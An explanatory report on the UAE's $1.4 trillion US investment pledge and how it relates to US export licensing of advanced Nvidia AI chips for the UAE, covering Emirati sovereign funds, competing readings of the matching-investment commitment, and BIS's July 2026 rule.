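# UAE investment pledges in the United States and access to American AI chips

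## What did the UAE promise to invest, and through whom?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate and the one with most of the oil, controls most of the country's state wealth. On 21 March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE had committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States. Two months later the two governments announced a technology agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in which the UAE also promised to back data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Throughout this period the UAE wanted permission to import advanced American AI chips in very large numbers, which only Washington could grant.

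### Why the UAE needs permission to buy chips

AI chips are processors that run many calculations in parallel. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of them, connected in a data center, and need more to run the finished model for users. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. A country without access to these chips will struggle to build or host the strongest models, even if it can write software and hire researchers. Access matters more to the UAE than to most countries. Holland and Maccioni reported for Reuters, in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, that the country is betting on AI, among other sectors, to move its economy away from energy.

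The same chips have military uses, so the United States controls their export. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants export licenses, which are permits to ship a controlled item to a particular foreign recipient. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China, saying that AI models trained on them could improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

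The UAE came under the controls a year later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement beyond China to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also on one of two lists of favored destinations. The change took effect on 17 November 2023. The UAE was in D:4, which concerns missile technology. In *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the law firm Kelley Drye used the UAE as its example of a newly covered country and attributed the expansion to a heightened risk of chips being diverted to China.

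On paper, the 2023 rule was fairly favorable to the UAE. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside the group that includes China, as long as the buyer had no parent company in that group. But exporters still had to apply, and U.S. officials still had to approve each large shipment, which gave the UAE a reason to stay on good terms with those officials.

Since 10 July 2026, fewer buyers have needed a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a final rule from BIS, sets the current terms. It took the UAE off the D:4 list and put it on a favored list. That change alone would have ended the chip license requirement in practice, because BIS now enforces it mainly against countries on the D lists. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted Emirati government agencies, certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries,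 and two Emirati AI companies. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, names the two as G42 and Core42. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply to keep it unless they have become US companies by then. Other commercial buyers in the UAE still need a license.

### What counts as an investment

Officials use investment terms loosely in their announcements, and much of the argument over the $1.4 trillion arises because people mean different things by the same terms.

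A pledge is a statement of intent, often a round number and a date. A signed commitment is a contract in which named parties agree to invest a stated sum, usually with conditions. Money spent is cash that has left the investor's account. A project can stay at the pledge stage for years, or never get past it, without any change in the headline figure.

Foreign investment in the United States takes two main forms. Foreign direct investment gives the investor a lasting stake in a business, which US statisticians define as at least 10% of the voting interest. An Emirati company that builds and owns a factory in the United States is making a direct investment. Portfolio investment covers smaller holdings, such as a 2% stake in a listed company, as well as bonds and many fund interests. Both bring capital into the country, though buying existing shares on a stock exchange doesn't build anything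 new. An order for American chips or aircraft is a US export rather than either kind of investment.

### The investors

Most of the money would have to come from sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds with mainly economic goals. Faisal Hasan, an asset manager in Dubai, described one such fund in The National's *L'imad Holding, Abu Dhabi's fourth investment pillar, will be economic diversifier* (2026) as a way to diversify the economy and "generate income for the future generation". A fund with that purpose would invest heavily in the United States even without a pledge, so it is hard to say how much of any later investment the pledge caused.

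The largest fund is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA). GDN Online cites an estimate that it holds nearly $1.2 trillion in assets, which is less than the UAE pledged. ADIA invests in shares, bonds, infrastructure, private equity and property (Khan, 2026, *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme*). Statisticians classify much of this as portfolio investment.

Mubadala is smaller and more active as an owner. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, counted more than 80 direct investments in the United States. Investors often call a holding "direct" when they bought it without an outside fund manager, whatever its size, so some of these may not meet the 10% test. Al Bayan's *مبادلة تستثمر 170 مليار دولار في الولايات المتحدة* (2026) put Mubadala's American holdings at $170 billion in August 2026. Fitzgerald reported that the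 United States accounts for 44% of the portfolio, which implies a fund of about $385 billion. Mubadala built up the $170 billion over many years, so the figure does not measure what it has invested since March 2025.

The name of the third fund, ADQ, causes confusion because Abu Dhabi moved the fund under a new company after the pledge. According to Global SWF, which tracks sovereign funds, Abu Dhabi set up ADQ in 2018 as a low-profile holding company for local state assets. It later began to invest abroad. On 30 January 2026, Abu Dhabi's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs put ADQ's assets under the new company, L'Imad, as Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution* (2026) reports. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) put those assets at $263 billion. In September 2026, L'Imad still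 held its shares in the ports operator AD Ports "through its subsidiary ADQ", according to MEED's *L'imad inches closer towards AD Ports full ownership* (2026). L'Imad is therefore both ADQ's parent and its successor, and it has taken over ADQ's American ventures, as UAE Perspectives' *Abu Dhabi Consolidates ADQ Under New Fund* (2026) notes.

MGX is Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company for AI, with stakes in American AI developers and infrastructure. XRG is the international investment arm of ADNOC, the state oil company, which launched it in November 2024. G42 is an AI company that is building the UAE's large AI campus, and Core42 is its computing subsidiary. G42 matters here mainly as a buyer of chips. MGX invests in the United States, and BIS also stated in the July 2026 rule that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for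 the UAE.

### Sheikh Tahnoon and Khaldoon Al Mubarak

Two men connect these institutions to one another and to Washington.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is a brother of the UAE's president, the country's national security adviser and the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He chairs ADIA, MGX and International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate. When he visited the White House in March 2025, he also chaired ADQ. He lost that post in the merger, since the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs L'Imad. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) reported that he chaired a meeting of MGX's board in October 2026, and Aletihad's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثاني لمجلس إدارة جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار* (2026) reported that he chaired one of ADIA's in late November. He also chairs the Investment Affairs Council, a body under the Supreme Council. Abu Dhabi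 Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting* says the council reviewed the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'Imad and ADNOC in June 2026, so he still has a supervisory role over L'Imad even though he does not chair it.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak is managing director and group chief executive of Mubadala. Sheikh Mansour, another of the president's brothers, chairs it. Al Mubarak is also vice chairman of MGX and chairman of Emirates Global Aluminium, the metals company behind one of the projects on the White House's list, according to ABANA's *His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, and he sits on L'Imad's board. In government, he chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority. The authority's official biography says he became secretary general of the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology in October 2025. It also lists him as the president's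 special envoy to China, the country that the export rules are meant to keep from getting American chips.

Al Mubarak led a delegation to Washington in June 2026 to advance the AI partnership. According to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026), the people he met included Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees BIS.

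Because so few people hold so many posts, the UAE's roles as a government and as an investor are hard to separate. When American officials discussed chips with Sheikh Tahnoon in March 2025, he was both the country's national security adviser and the chairman of three large pools of capital.

### The announcement of March 2025

Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington from 17 to 20 March 2025 with the heads of major Emirati funds and companies. On 18 March he met President Trump in the Oval Office and then attended a dinner with Vance and several Cabinet members. He also met the leaders of American technology companies to discuss "the governance and export of AI", according to the US-UAE Business Council's *H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan Engages with U.S. Tech Leaders*, so the trip covered both chips and investment.

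The White House published the figure on the Friday in *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). The release said that after the meeting the UAE "proudly committed" to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework" in the United States, which would "substantially increase the UAE's existing investments" in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and American manufacturing. It then listed five items.

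| Item | Emirati investor | Sum stated | What was new on 21 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, which raises money for data centers and their power supply | MGX, alongside BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners | Up to $100 billion in total | Nvidia and xAI joined an existing partnership |
| Energy infrastructure and data centers, with the US firm Energy Capital Partners | ADQ | $25 billion | Nothing: the partners had announced it two days earlier |
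| NextDecade's plant in Texas for exporting liquefied natural gas | XRG | None | Nothing: ADNOC had made it public in 2024 |
| Mining partnership with Orion Resource Partners for critical minerals | ADQ | $1.2 billion | Not fully new, by Reuters's reading |
| Aluminum smelter | Emirates Global Aluminium | None | The plan to invest |

Only the smelter looked fully new to Holland and Maccioni. It would be the first built in the United States in 35 years and would nearly double the country's aluminum production. But a company spokesperson told them the company had wanted an American smelter "for several years". The White House wrote that the company "plans to invest" but gave no sum.

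The stated sums come to $126.2 billion, about 9% of $1.4 trillion. Even that overstates the Emirati share, because $100 billion was the most the AI Infrastructure Partnership would "seek to mobilize" from everyone involved, including American firms. Without it, the total drops to $26.2 billion, or less than 2%. The $25 billion may not all be Emirati money either, because it was for a joint venture, which The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* (2026) describes as aimed at new power generation for data centers and industry. The release mentions securing supplies of minerals through the mining partnership but doesn't specify whether any of the mines would be in the United States. XRG had "additional plans" for American gas, chemicals, energy infrastructure and low-carbon projects, again without figures.

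Nothing else in the release makes up the difference. Reuters noted the same day that the White House had not outlined how the investments would reach $1.4 trillion, and the business newsletter EnterpriseAM also found a mix of old and new deals and no explanation of the total.

The release gives no yearly targets, no share for each fund, and no rule about what counts. A ten-year plan cannot name every project at the start, since no fund knows in 2025 which companies it will want to buy in 2032, but it can include details like these. The release says the framework "increases" existing investments, which could mean $1.4 trillion in new money on top of what Emirati investors already held, or an increase in their American holdings to a total of $1.4 trillion. The difference between the two readings is the value of those existing holdings, and Mubadala alone holds $170 billion in the United States.

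The looser wording soon disappeared. The US-UAE Business Council's account omits the word "framework" and has the UAE investing "over $1.4 trillion" over ten years. By 15 May 2025, when Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described the $1.4 trillion as "previously committed" investment. That fact sheet kept the $200 billion of new deals separate from the $1.4 trillion. It called the new deals "commercial deals", which could include American exports, but counted them toward a total of more than $2 trillion in Gulf "investment agreements".

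## How was the investment tied to AI chips?

The two governments signed a framework, the AI Acceleration Partnership, in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the day of that fact sheet. People on both sides had already linked the money to chips. In March, the $1.4 trillion pledge helped Sheikh Tahnoon's pitch for easier access to Nvidia's chips, according to the Bloomberg report *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025).

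The framework made that link part of an understanding between governments, but officials' descriptions of the UAE's side of it differ by billions of dollars.

### The published descriptions

The White House gave the most demanding version of the matching commitment. It wrote that the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also wrote that the AI agreement "supports" the $1.4 trillion pledge, which suggests that matching investments count toward the pledge rather than adding to it. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

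The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), published a day later, contains no duty to make matching investments. Its main commitment is that Washington will "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a data center in Abu Dhabi that can draw 1 gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Under the heading of a "UAE investment program in digital infrastructure in the US", the ministry announced a joint effort to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. The UAE wanted this because state-owned investors can face long security reviews when they buy into sensitive American companies. The ministry also promised a working group within 30 days to implement the framework and monitor progress, but it did not mention keeping a tally of matching investments.

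The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) is mostly about the site in Abu Dhabi. It describes a 1-gigawatt data center as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles. G42 will build the campus, and American companies will help operate it. Its computing power is for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The department was vague about investment in the United States. G42 would lead a consortium that invests in AI infrastructure "globally, including in the US", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "major investment" in both countries.

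Only the White House stated that day how much the UAE had to do. I see little support for reading the ministry's silence as disagreement.

In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure buildout", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The bureau gave no size, ratio or deadline for these investments.

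Emirati officials have still avoided the White House's wording. In the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), issued thirteen days after the signing, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described "dual investments". One was a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the other was "UAE investment into digital infrastructure in the U.S.", for which he gave no figure. The embassy's later page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes a "two-way investment street" in which Emirati funds help finance and build American computing and energy projects. It also gives a size for the Abu Dhabi campus but none for the American projects.

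The companies were no more specific about the investment. A week after the signing, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will be the first large installation on the campus. Their joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), says UAE entities will "expand" their investments in American digital infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States.

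### The reported chip numbers

None of the three government announcements gives a number of chips. Reuters reported at the time, in a story KSL reprinted as *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned giving the UAE greater access to advanced chips.

The widely quoted figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed officials and other unnamed people who knew about the talks. Two days before the signing, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the UAE might import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Their sources warned that the terms could still change. According to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*, Reuters later called the arrangement a preliminary agreement that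 would last at least through 2027. The House China Select Committee (2025) had no firmer information, and its June 2025 letter to Lutnick referred to a "reported export cap".

The number of chips had grown quickly. Before Trump's trip to the Gulf, the United States had at one point planned on about 100,000 a year, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. Some officials felt that the United States had not received enough in return for the increase, particularly on China.

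The Abu Dhabi campus's power supply shows the scale of the increase. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that ratio, 100,000 new chips would need 200 megawatts. The campus would take 25 years to fill at 100,000 chips a year and five years at 500,000.

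A count of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, since each generation of chips is faster than the last. For this reason, the House China Select Committee wanted agreements to limit total computing power. Hawkins and colleagues estimated G42's share over the life of the deal as the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. If G42 received 100,000 chips a year for three years, each would need the computing power of three to five H100s to reach that total.

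### Two rules for the match

The White House's commitment compares data centers in the United States with those in the UAE. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who was central to the talks, made the same comparison on social media that May, writing that the UAE would "fund the build-out of AI infrastructure in the U.S." on at least the same scale, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025).

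Bloomberg's report in The Star describes a different rule, under which the UAE matches "what it receives in chip shipments, on a dollar-for-dollar basis" with investment in the United States. So a billion dollars of chips would require a billion dollars of investment, whatever that money buys. The report does not attribute the rule to anyone, but it quotes an unnamed US official saying that the first licenses followed concrete Emirati plans for a "reciprocal amount" of investment, which is consistent with the rule.

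Some accounts describe a match between spending in the Gulf and spending in the United States. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks said there was a "matching requirement" and that Gulf states "have to spend and invest at least as much" in the United States as at home. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that for each dollar the UAE puts into the campus, it puts another into American AI infrastructure. A source told Axios to expect $8 billion to $10 billion in each country. This is also a dollar-for-dollar match, but it is based on spending on the Abu Dhabi project, which can include land, buildings and power as well as chips. People who call the deal "dollar for dollar" often don't specify which spending they mean.

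The origin of the phrase "dollar-for-dollar" is uncertain. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* attributes a dollar-for-dollar contribution to OpenAI's press release, but OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises Emirati investment in American Stargate sites without giving a ratio.

American officials regard investment as part of what other countries give in exchange for access to chips. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft US rule for chip exports worldwide raised the possibility of requiring foreign nations to invest in American AI data centers, or give security guarantees, before they could receive 200,000 chips or more. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and pointed to its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the approach it might formalize.

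### What a 500-megawatt site would cost the UAE

The Abu Dhabi campus illustrates the gap between the rules. The UAE Embassy expects it to bring 500 megawatts of capacity online in 2026, which would support about 250,000 chips by Heim's ratio.

Prices are harder. The US official who confirmed the first licenses would not give the value of the chips. But a rough price can be worked out from two estimates by Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology:

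- $14.4 billion for Stargate UAE, with 1 gigawatt and about 100,000 chips in its first phase
- up to $6.4 billion for a Saudi project with 500 megawatts and 18,000 chips

Doubling the Saudi project gives 1 gigawatt and 36,000 chips for $12.8 billion. Stargate UAE has 64,000 more chips than that and costs $1.6 billion more, so each extra chip costs $25,000. Subtracting the cost of the chips leaves about $11.9 million per megawatt for everything else. This assumes Chavez priced both projects the same way, though the results look plausible.

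At $25,000 each, 250,000 chips cost $6.25 billion. That is what the UAE would owe under the dollar-for-dollar rule.

Under the matching commitment, the United States would need another 500-megawatt site with equally powerful computers. The buildings and power equipment would cost about $5.95 billion and the chips another $6.25 billion, for a total of $12.2 billion. The total could be much higher. The headline of *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* pairs a trillion dollars with 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. A headline supports only a rough estimate, but at that price the American site would cost $25 billion.

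The obligation could also be much smaller if the UAE had to match only the chips that an Emirati company owns. If the reported national split applied to this site, G42 would have a fifth of the chips, worth $1.25 billion.

| Rule | What the UAE must match | Investment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar-for-dollar, G42's chips only | 50,000 chips | $1.25 billion |
| Dollar-for-dollar, all chips | 250,000 chips | $6.25 billion |
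| Matching commitment, lower price | A complete 500-megawatt site | $12.2 billion |
| Matching commitment, higher price | A complete 500-megawatt site | $25 billion |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, partly because of differences in the prices used rather than in the rules. The $50 billion per gigawatt probably includes servers and networking equipment. If officials count those as "chips", the dollar-for-dollar requirement would rise too. At the lower price, which treats chips the same way under both rules, the matching commitment costs about twice as much as the dollar-for-dollar one.

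That comparison assumes the UAE pays for the whole American site, which it may not have to do. The White House's wording covers data centers that the UAE invests in or finances, and it sets no minimum share. Suppose an Emirati fund puts up a tenth of the money for a $25 billion, 500-megawatt site, and American partners and lenders provide the rest. If all 500 megawatts count, the UAE would meet the matching commitment for $2.5 billion, well under the $6.25 billion required by the dollar-for-dollar rule, even though matching sounds more demanding.

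Most of the $1.4 trillion pledge would have to consist of investments unrelated to matching chips or data centers. At $25,000 each, 500,000 chips a year would require the UAE to invest $12.5 billion a year. Even if the arrangement lasted the full ten years, the total would be $125 billion, or 9% of the pledge. Matching the entire 5-gigawatt campus at the higher price would take $250 billion, or 18%.

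### What the wording leaves open

Whether the UAE is keeping its promise depends on what counts, and the published descriptions leave a lot of room.

In October 2025, MGX joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI in a $40 billion takeover of Aligned Data Centers, which builds and runs data centers in North and South America, according to Cryptopolitan's *UAE's MGX links with Nvidia and Sequoia to fuel AI infrastructure expansion* (2025). Buying Aligned is a way to "invest in" data centers, so its American sites could count under the White House's wording. But a takeover pays the previous owners, and it adds computing power only if the buyers later spend more money to expand. Sacks's "build-out" and BIS's "buildout" both suggest new construction, which is the more sensible reading of a promise meant to keep American capacity ahead of what the UAE builds. If a takeover does count, someone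 also has to decide how many of Aligned's megawatts to attribute to MGX and how many to its American partners.

Power plants raise a similar problem. The White House mentioned only data centers, while the UAE Embassy says Emirati funds are also financing "energy infrastructure." A gas plant can supply a data center with electricity, but it has no computing capacity to compare with that of facilities in Abu Dhabi.

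It is unclear whether money that the UAE committed before the framework existed counts. MGX was already an investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project by May 2025, as IEEE ComSoc noted, and it had helped to found the AI Infrastructure Partnership before the $1.4 trillion pledge. The White House did not give a date from which investments would count. Read literally, its wording compares the data centers that the UAE backs in the United States with those in the UAE, so old investments would count as much as new ones. Other accounts imply new money. Axios wrote of an "additional dollar", and the companies behind Stargate UAE wrote that Emirati investments would "expand". The distinction matters because an investment that MGX would have made anyway gives the United States nothing extra in return for the chips.

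The largest open question is whether anyone owes matching investment for the chips that go to American companies, which may be four-fifths of the total. Lutnick wrote that advanced data centers in the UAE would need operators approved by the US government, and gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples, according to The National (2025).

The White House's wording covers all data centers "in the UAE", whoever owns them, so Abu Dhabi would have to back new capacity in the United States every time Microsoft expanded in the Emirates. The dollar-for-dollar rule is less clear, because it covers chips that the UAE "receives", which may or may not include chips that Microsoft ships to its own data center there. In another version, from a New York Times report quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, G42 "and its partners"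 would invest as much in American data centers as in the Emirates. If those partners include companies such as OpenAI and Oracle, they could meet much of the obligation with American data centers they were going to build anyway.

In its July 2026 rule, BIS exempted eight American companies from licensing, according to the Federal Register: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS attached no investment condition to their shipments or to G42's, and did not state who, if anyone, must match those shipments with investment.

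## Did investment decide when the chips were released?

If the United States released the chips in exchange for investment, officials would have issued licenses when Emirati investments moved forward and withheld them when the investments stalled. They seem to have done roughly that with the first licenses of 2025, but later decisions did not follow the pattern. The Commerce Department publicly tied G42's first approval to security, and BIS exempted the main buyers from licensing in July 2026, a few months after the UAE had helped the United States in a war with Iran.

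The UAE had also received some chips before it promised the $1.4 trillion. President Biden's officials slowed approvals while they worked on a worldwide system of caps, but they issued some licenses for the UAE near the end of his term, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star. Microsoft was among the recipients, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). So a pledge wasn't strictly necessary for getting chips, but the UAE wanted far more of them from the Trump administration.

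### The delay in 2025

After the two governments signed the May 2025 framework, months went by without a license. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as well as some Emirati officials and several officials in the Trump administration, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its American investments before he approved Nvidia's exports, and that it had not yet done so.

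On this account, Lutnick was asking the UAE to turn its pledges into signed commitments. The UAE had already made many pledges, and half of ADQ's $25 billion energy and data center venture would, on paper, have covered several billion dollars of chips. If Lutnick was still waiting, he wanted something firmer than an announcement, or something the UAE had not already promised.

People close to the deal disagreed about the cause of the delay. Some privately blamed Lutnick, while an Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns about how things were going. White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that Lutnick and Sacks were "working diligently to get deals done", which leaves open whether the condition existed. Tom's Hardware also mentioned security concerns over the UAE's ties with China. Al-Monitor's *Why the Nvidia-UAE chip deal has stalled* blamed "regulatory and logistical hurdles". These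 accounts could all be true, since BIS staff could have been working through applications and security terms while Lutnick pressed for investments.

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved the first licenses, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to a US official, the approval followed concrete Emirati plans for reciprocal investment. Bloomberg's sources said the timing of further licenses would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed.

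This is the best evidence that money affected the timing, but Bloomberg did not name its sources. The official would not give the value of the investments. Without a value or a list of projects, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the investments were new or whether they matched the chips. "Concrete plans" also sounds weaker than the finalized investments that Lutnick reportedly wanted, so he may have settled for less. The Associated Press later stated as fact that the UAE's access to chips "is tied to" the $1.4 trillion pledge, without citing a source.

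The dates are also slightly uncertain. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved licenses for it in September, under "stringent" safeguards. Bloomberg described the licenses it reported in October as the first for Nvidia AI chips in the UAE since Trump took office, so the two accounts probably concern some of the same permits. If so, BIS was already approving chip exports in September, while Al-Monitor was still explaining in October why the deal had stalled. The press reports can't show exactly when the Emirati plans became concrete or how soon afterwards BIS acted, though a few weeks matter little in a delay of four or five months.

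The published terms leave open whether the UAE owes matching investment for chips that go to American companies, but the October report offers some evidence. None of the first licenses covered chips for G42. Microsoft's licenses were for data centers in the UAE, part of a planned $15.2 billion investment there. If the US official was right about the reciprocal plans, the UAE was promising to match chips that an American company would own, at least in part. This broad reading of the dollar-for-dollar rule would be expensive for the UAE, since American companies may receive four-fifths of all the chips.

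### G42's first approval

Trump cast some doubt on the whole policy in early November 2025. When a television interviewer asked him about selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, he said the United States would not let anybody else have them. The next day, Microsoft announced its chip shipments to the UAE, including Nvidia's advanced GB300s.

On 19 November, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approval depended on G42 "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. The statement mentioned the US-UAE partnership but no Emirati investment. This omission is some evidence that investment was not a condition of the approval, because a US official had told Bloomberg about the investment plans a month earlier and the administration likes to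 publicize foreign investment. But a department can leave a condition out of a press release.

The same statement gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the approvals came hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum. Two countries with separate investment promises were therefore allowed the same number of chips on the same day, which would be unlikely if officials had been matching chips to each country's investments dollar for dollar. The crown prince's visit is a simpler explanation for the date, although it doesn't explain why officials thought G42 was ready.

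The allowance of 35,000 chips was also small, about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 reportedly expected. At the rough price of $25,000 a chip used earlier, 35,000 chips would cost $875 million. The UAE had announced American investments many times larger, so money is unlikely to have limited the number.

G42 needed more than 35,000 chips for its plans. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. By Heim's ratio of 2 kilowatts a chip, that many chips would use only 70 megawatts. Newer chips may draw more power, but G42 would probably still need further approvals or chips that its American partners brought in.

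In the months that followed, American officials talked mostly about security. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department undersecretary for economic policy, testified to Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to let American officials confirm that nobody is using G42's computing clusters in breach of US export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said it might spread to other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the AI supply chain.

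The State Department was more cautious after a working group of the two governments met on 26 March. It described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But it said G42's separate "Regulated Technology Environment" was already operating. The department also reaffirmed the UAE's continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

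### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced much of this case-by-case approval with a list. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, when BIS filed it for public inspection. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) gives the official publication date as 14 July, which may be why some accounts use that date for the rule.

The change was narrower than some headlines implied. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that press coverage described advanced computing hardware as license-free for the UAE, but points to a "carve-out" for exactly that hardware. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that only approved entities can get the chips.

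| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips since 10 July 2026 | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | None |
| Eight listed American companies and their subsidiaries | No license needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None stated |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

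The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A purchaser or intermediary need not be. An unlisted leasing company could therefore buy chips for delivery to G42 without a license, but G42 could not use its exemption to import chips for an unlisted telecoms company.

State-owned companies do not share the government's exemption. BIS wrote that its approval of government agencies "does not extend" to state-owned corporations, or to the agencies' contractors and grantees. It gave no reason, but a plausible one is that exempting every state-owned company would let a large part of the Emirati economy import advanced chips without BIS first checking how each company would protect them. Exempting contractors could also cover companies that are not Emirati.

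A company that BIS left out can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. For the separate exemption covering military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), BIS wrote that it would consider a commercial applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. It set no comparable test for chips, and it did not mention investment as a test for either. The Commerce Secretary therefore has plenty of discretion, and could still ask an applicant's owners to invest in the United States first.

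MGX is the only company to which BIS promised favorable review, though the promise appears in BIS's explanation of the rule and not in the regulatory text. Because MGX invests in American AI developers, the promise looks more like a reward for investing than any other part of the rule does. But BIS did not explain the promise, and the standing in Washington of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, may have mattered as much as MGX's investments.

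BIS listed the UAE's investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion, among its reasons for the whole rule, but it began with security. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also praised the UAE's own export controls and its importance as a trading hub.

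Whatever BIS's motives, the rule weakened the link between investment and access to chips. Until July, an official who wanted more investment could hold up a shipment by not approving its license. The listed American companies no longer need that approval, and their exemption has no end date. BIS estimated that the whole rule would save exporters only about 50 license applications a year, but a single decision could give an official a lot of bargaining power. G42's first approval alone covered up to 35,000 chips.

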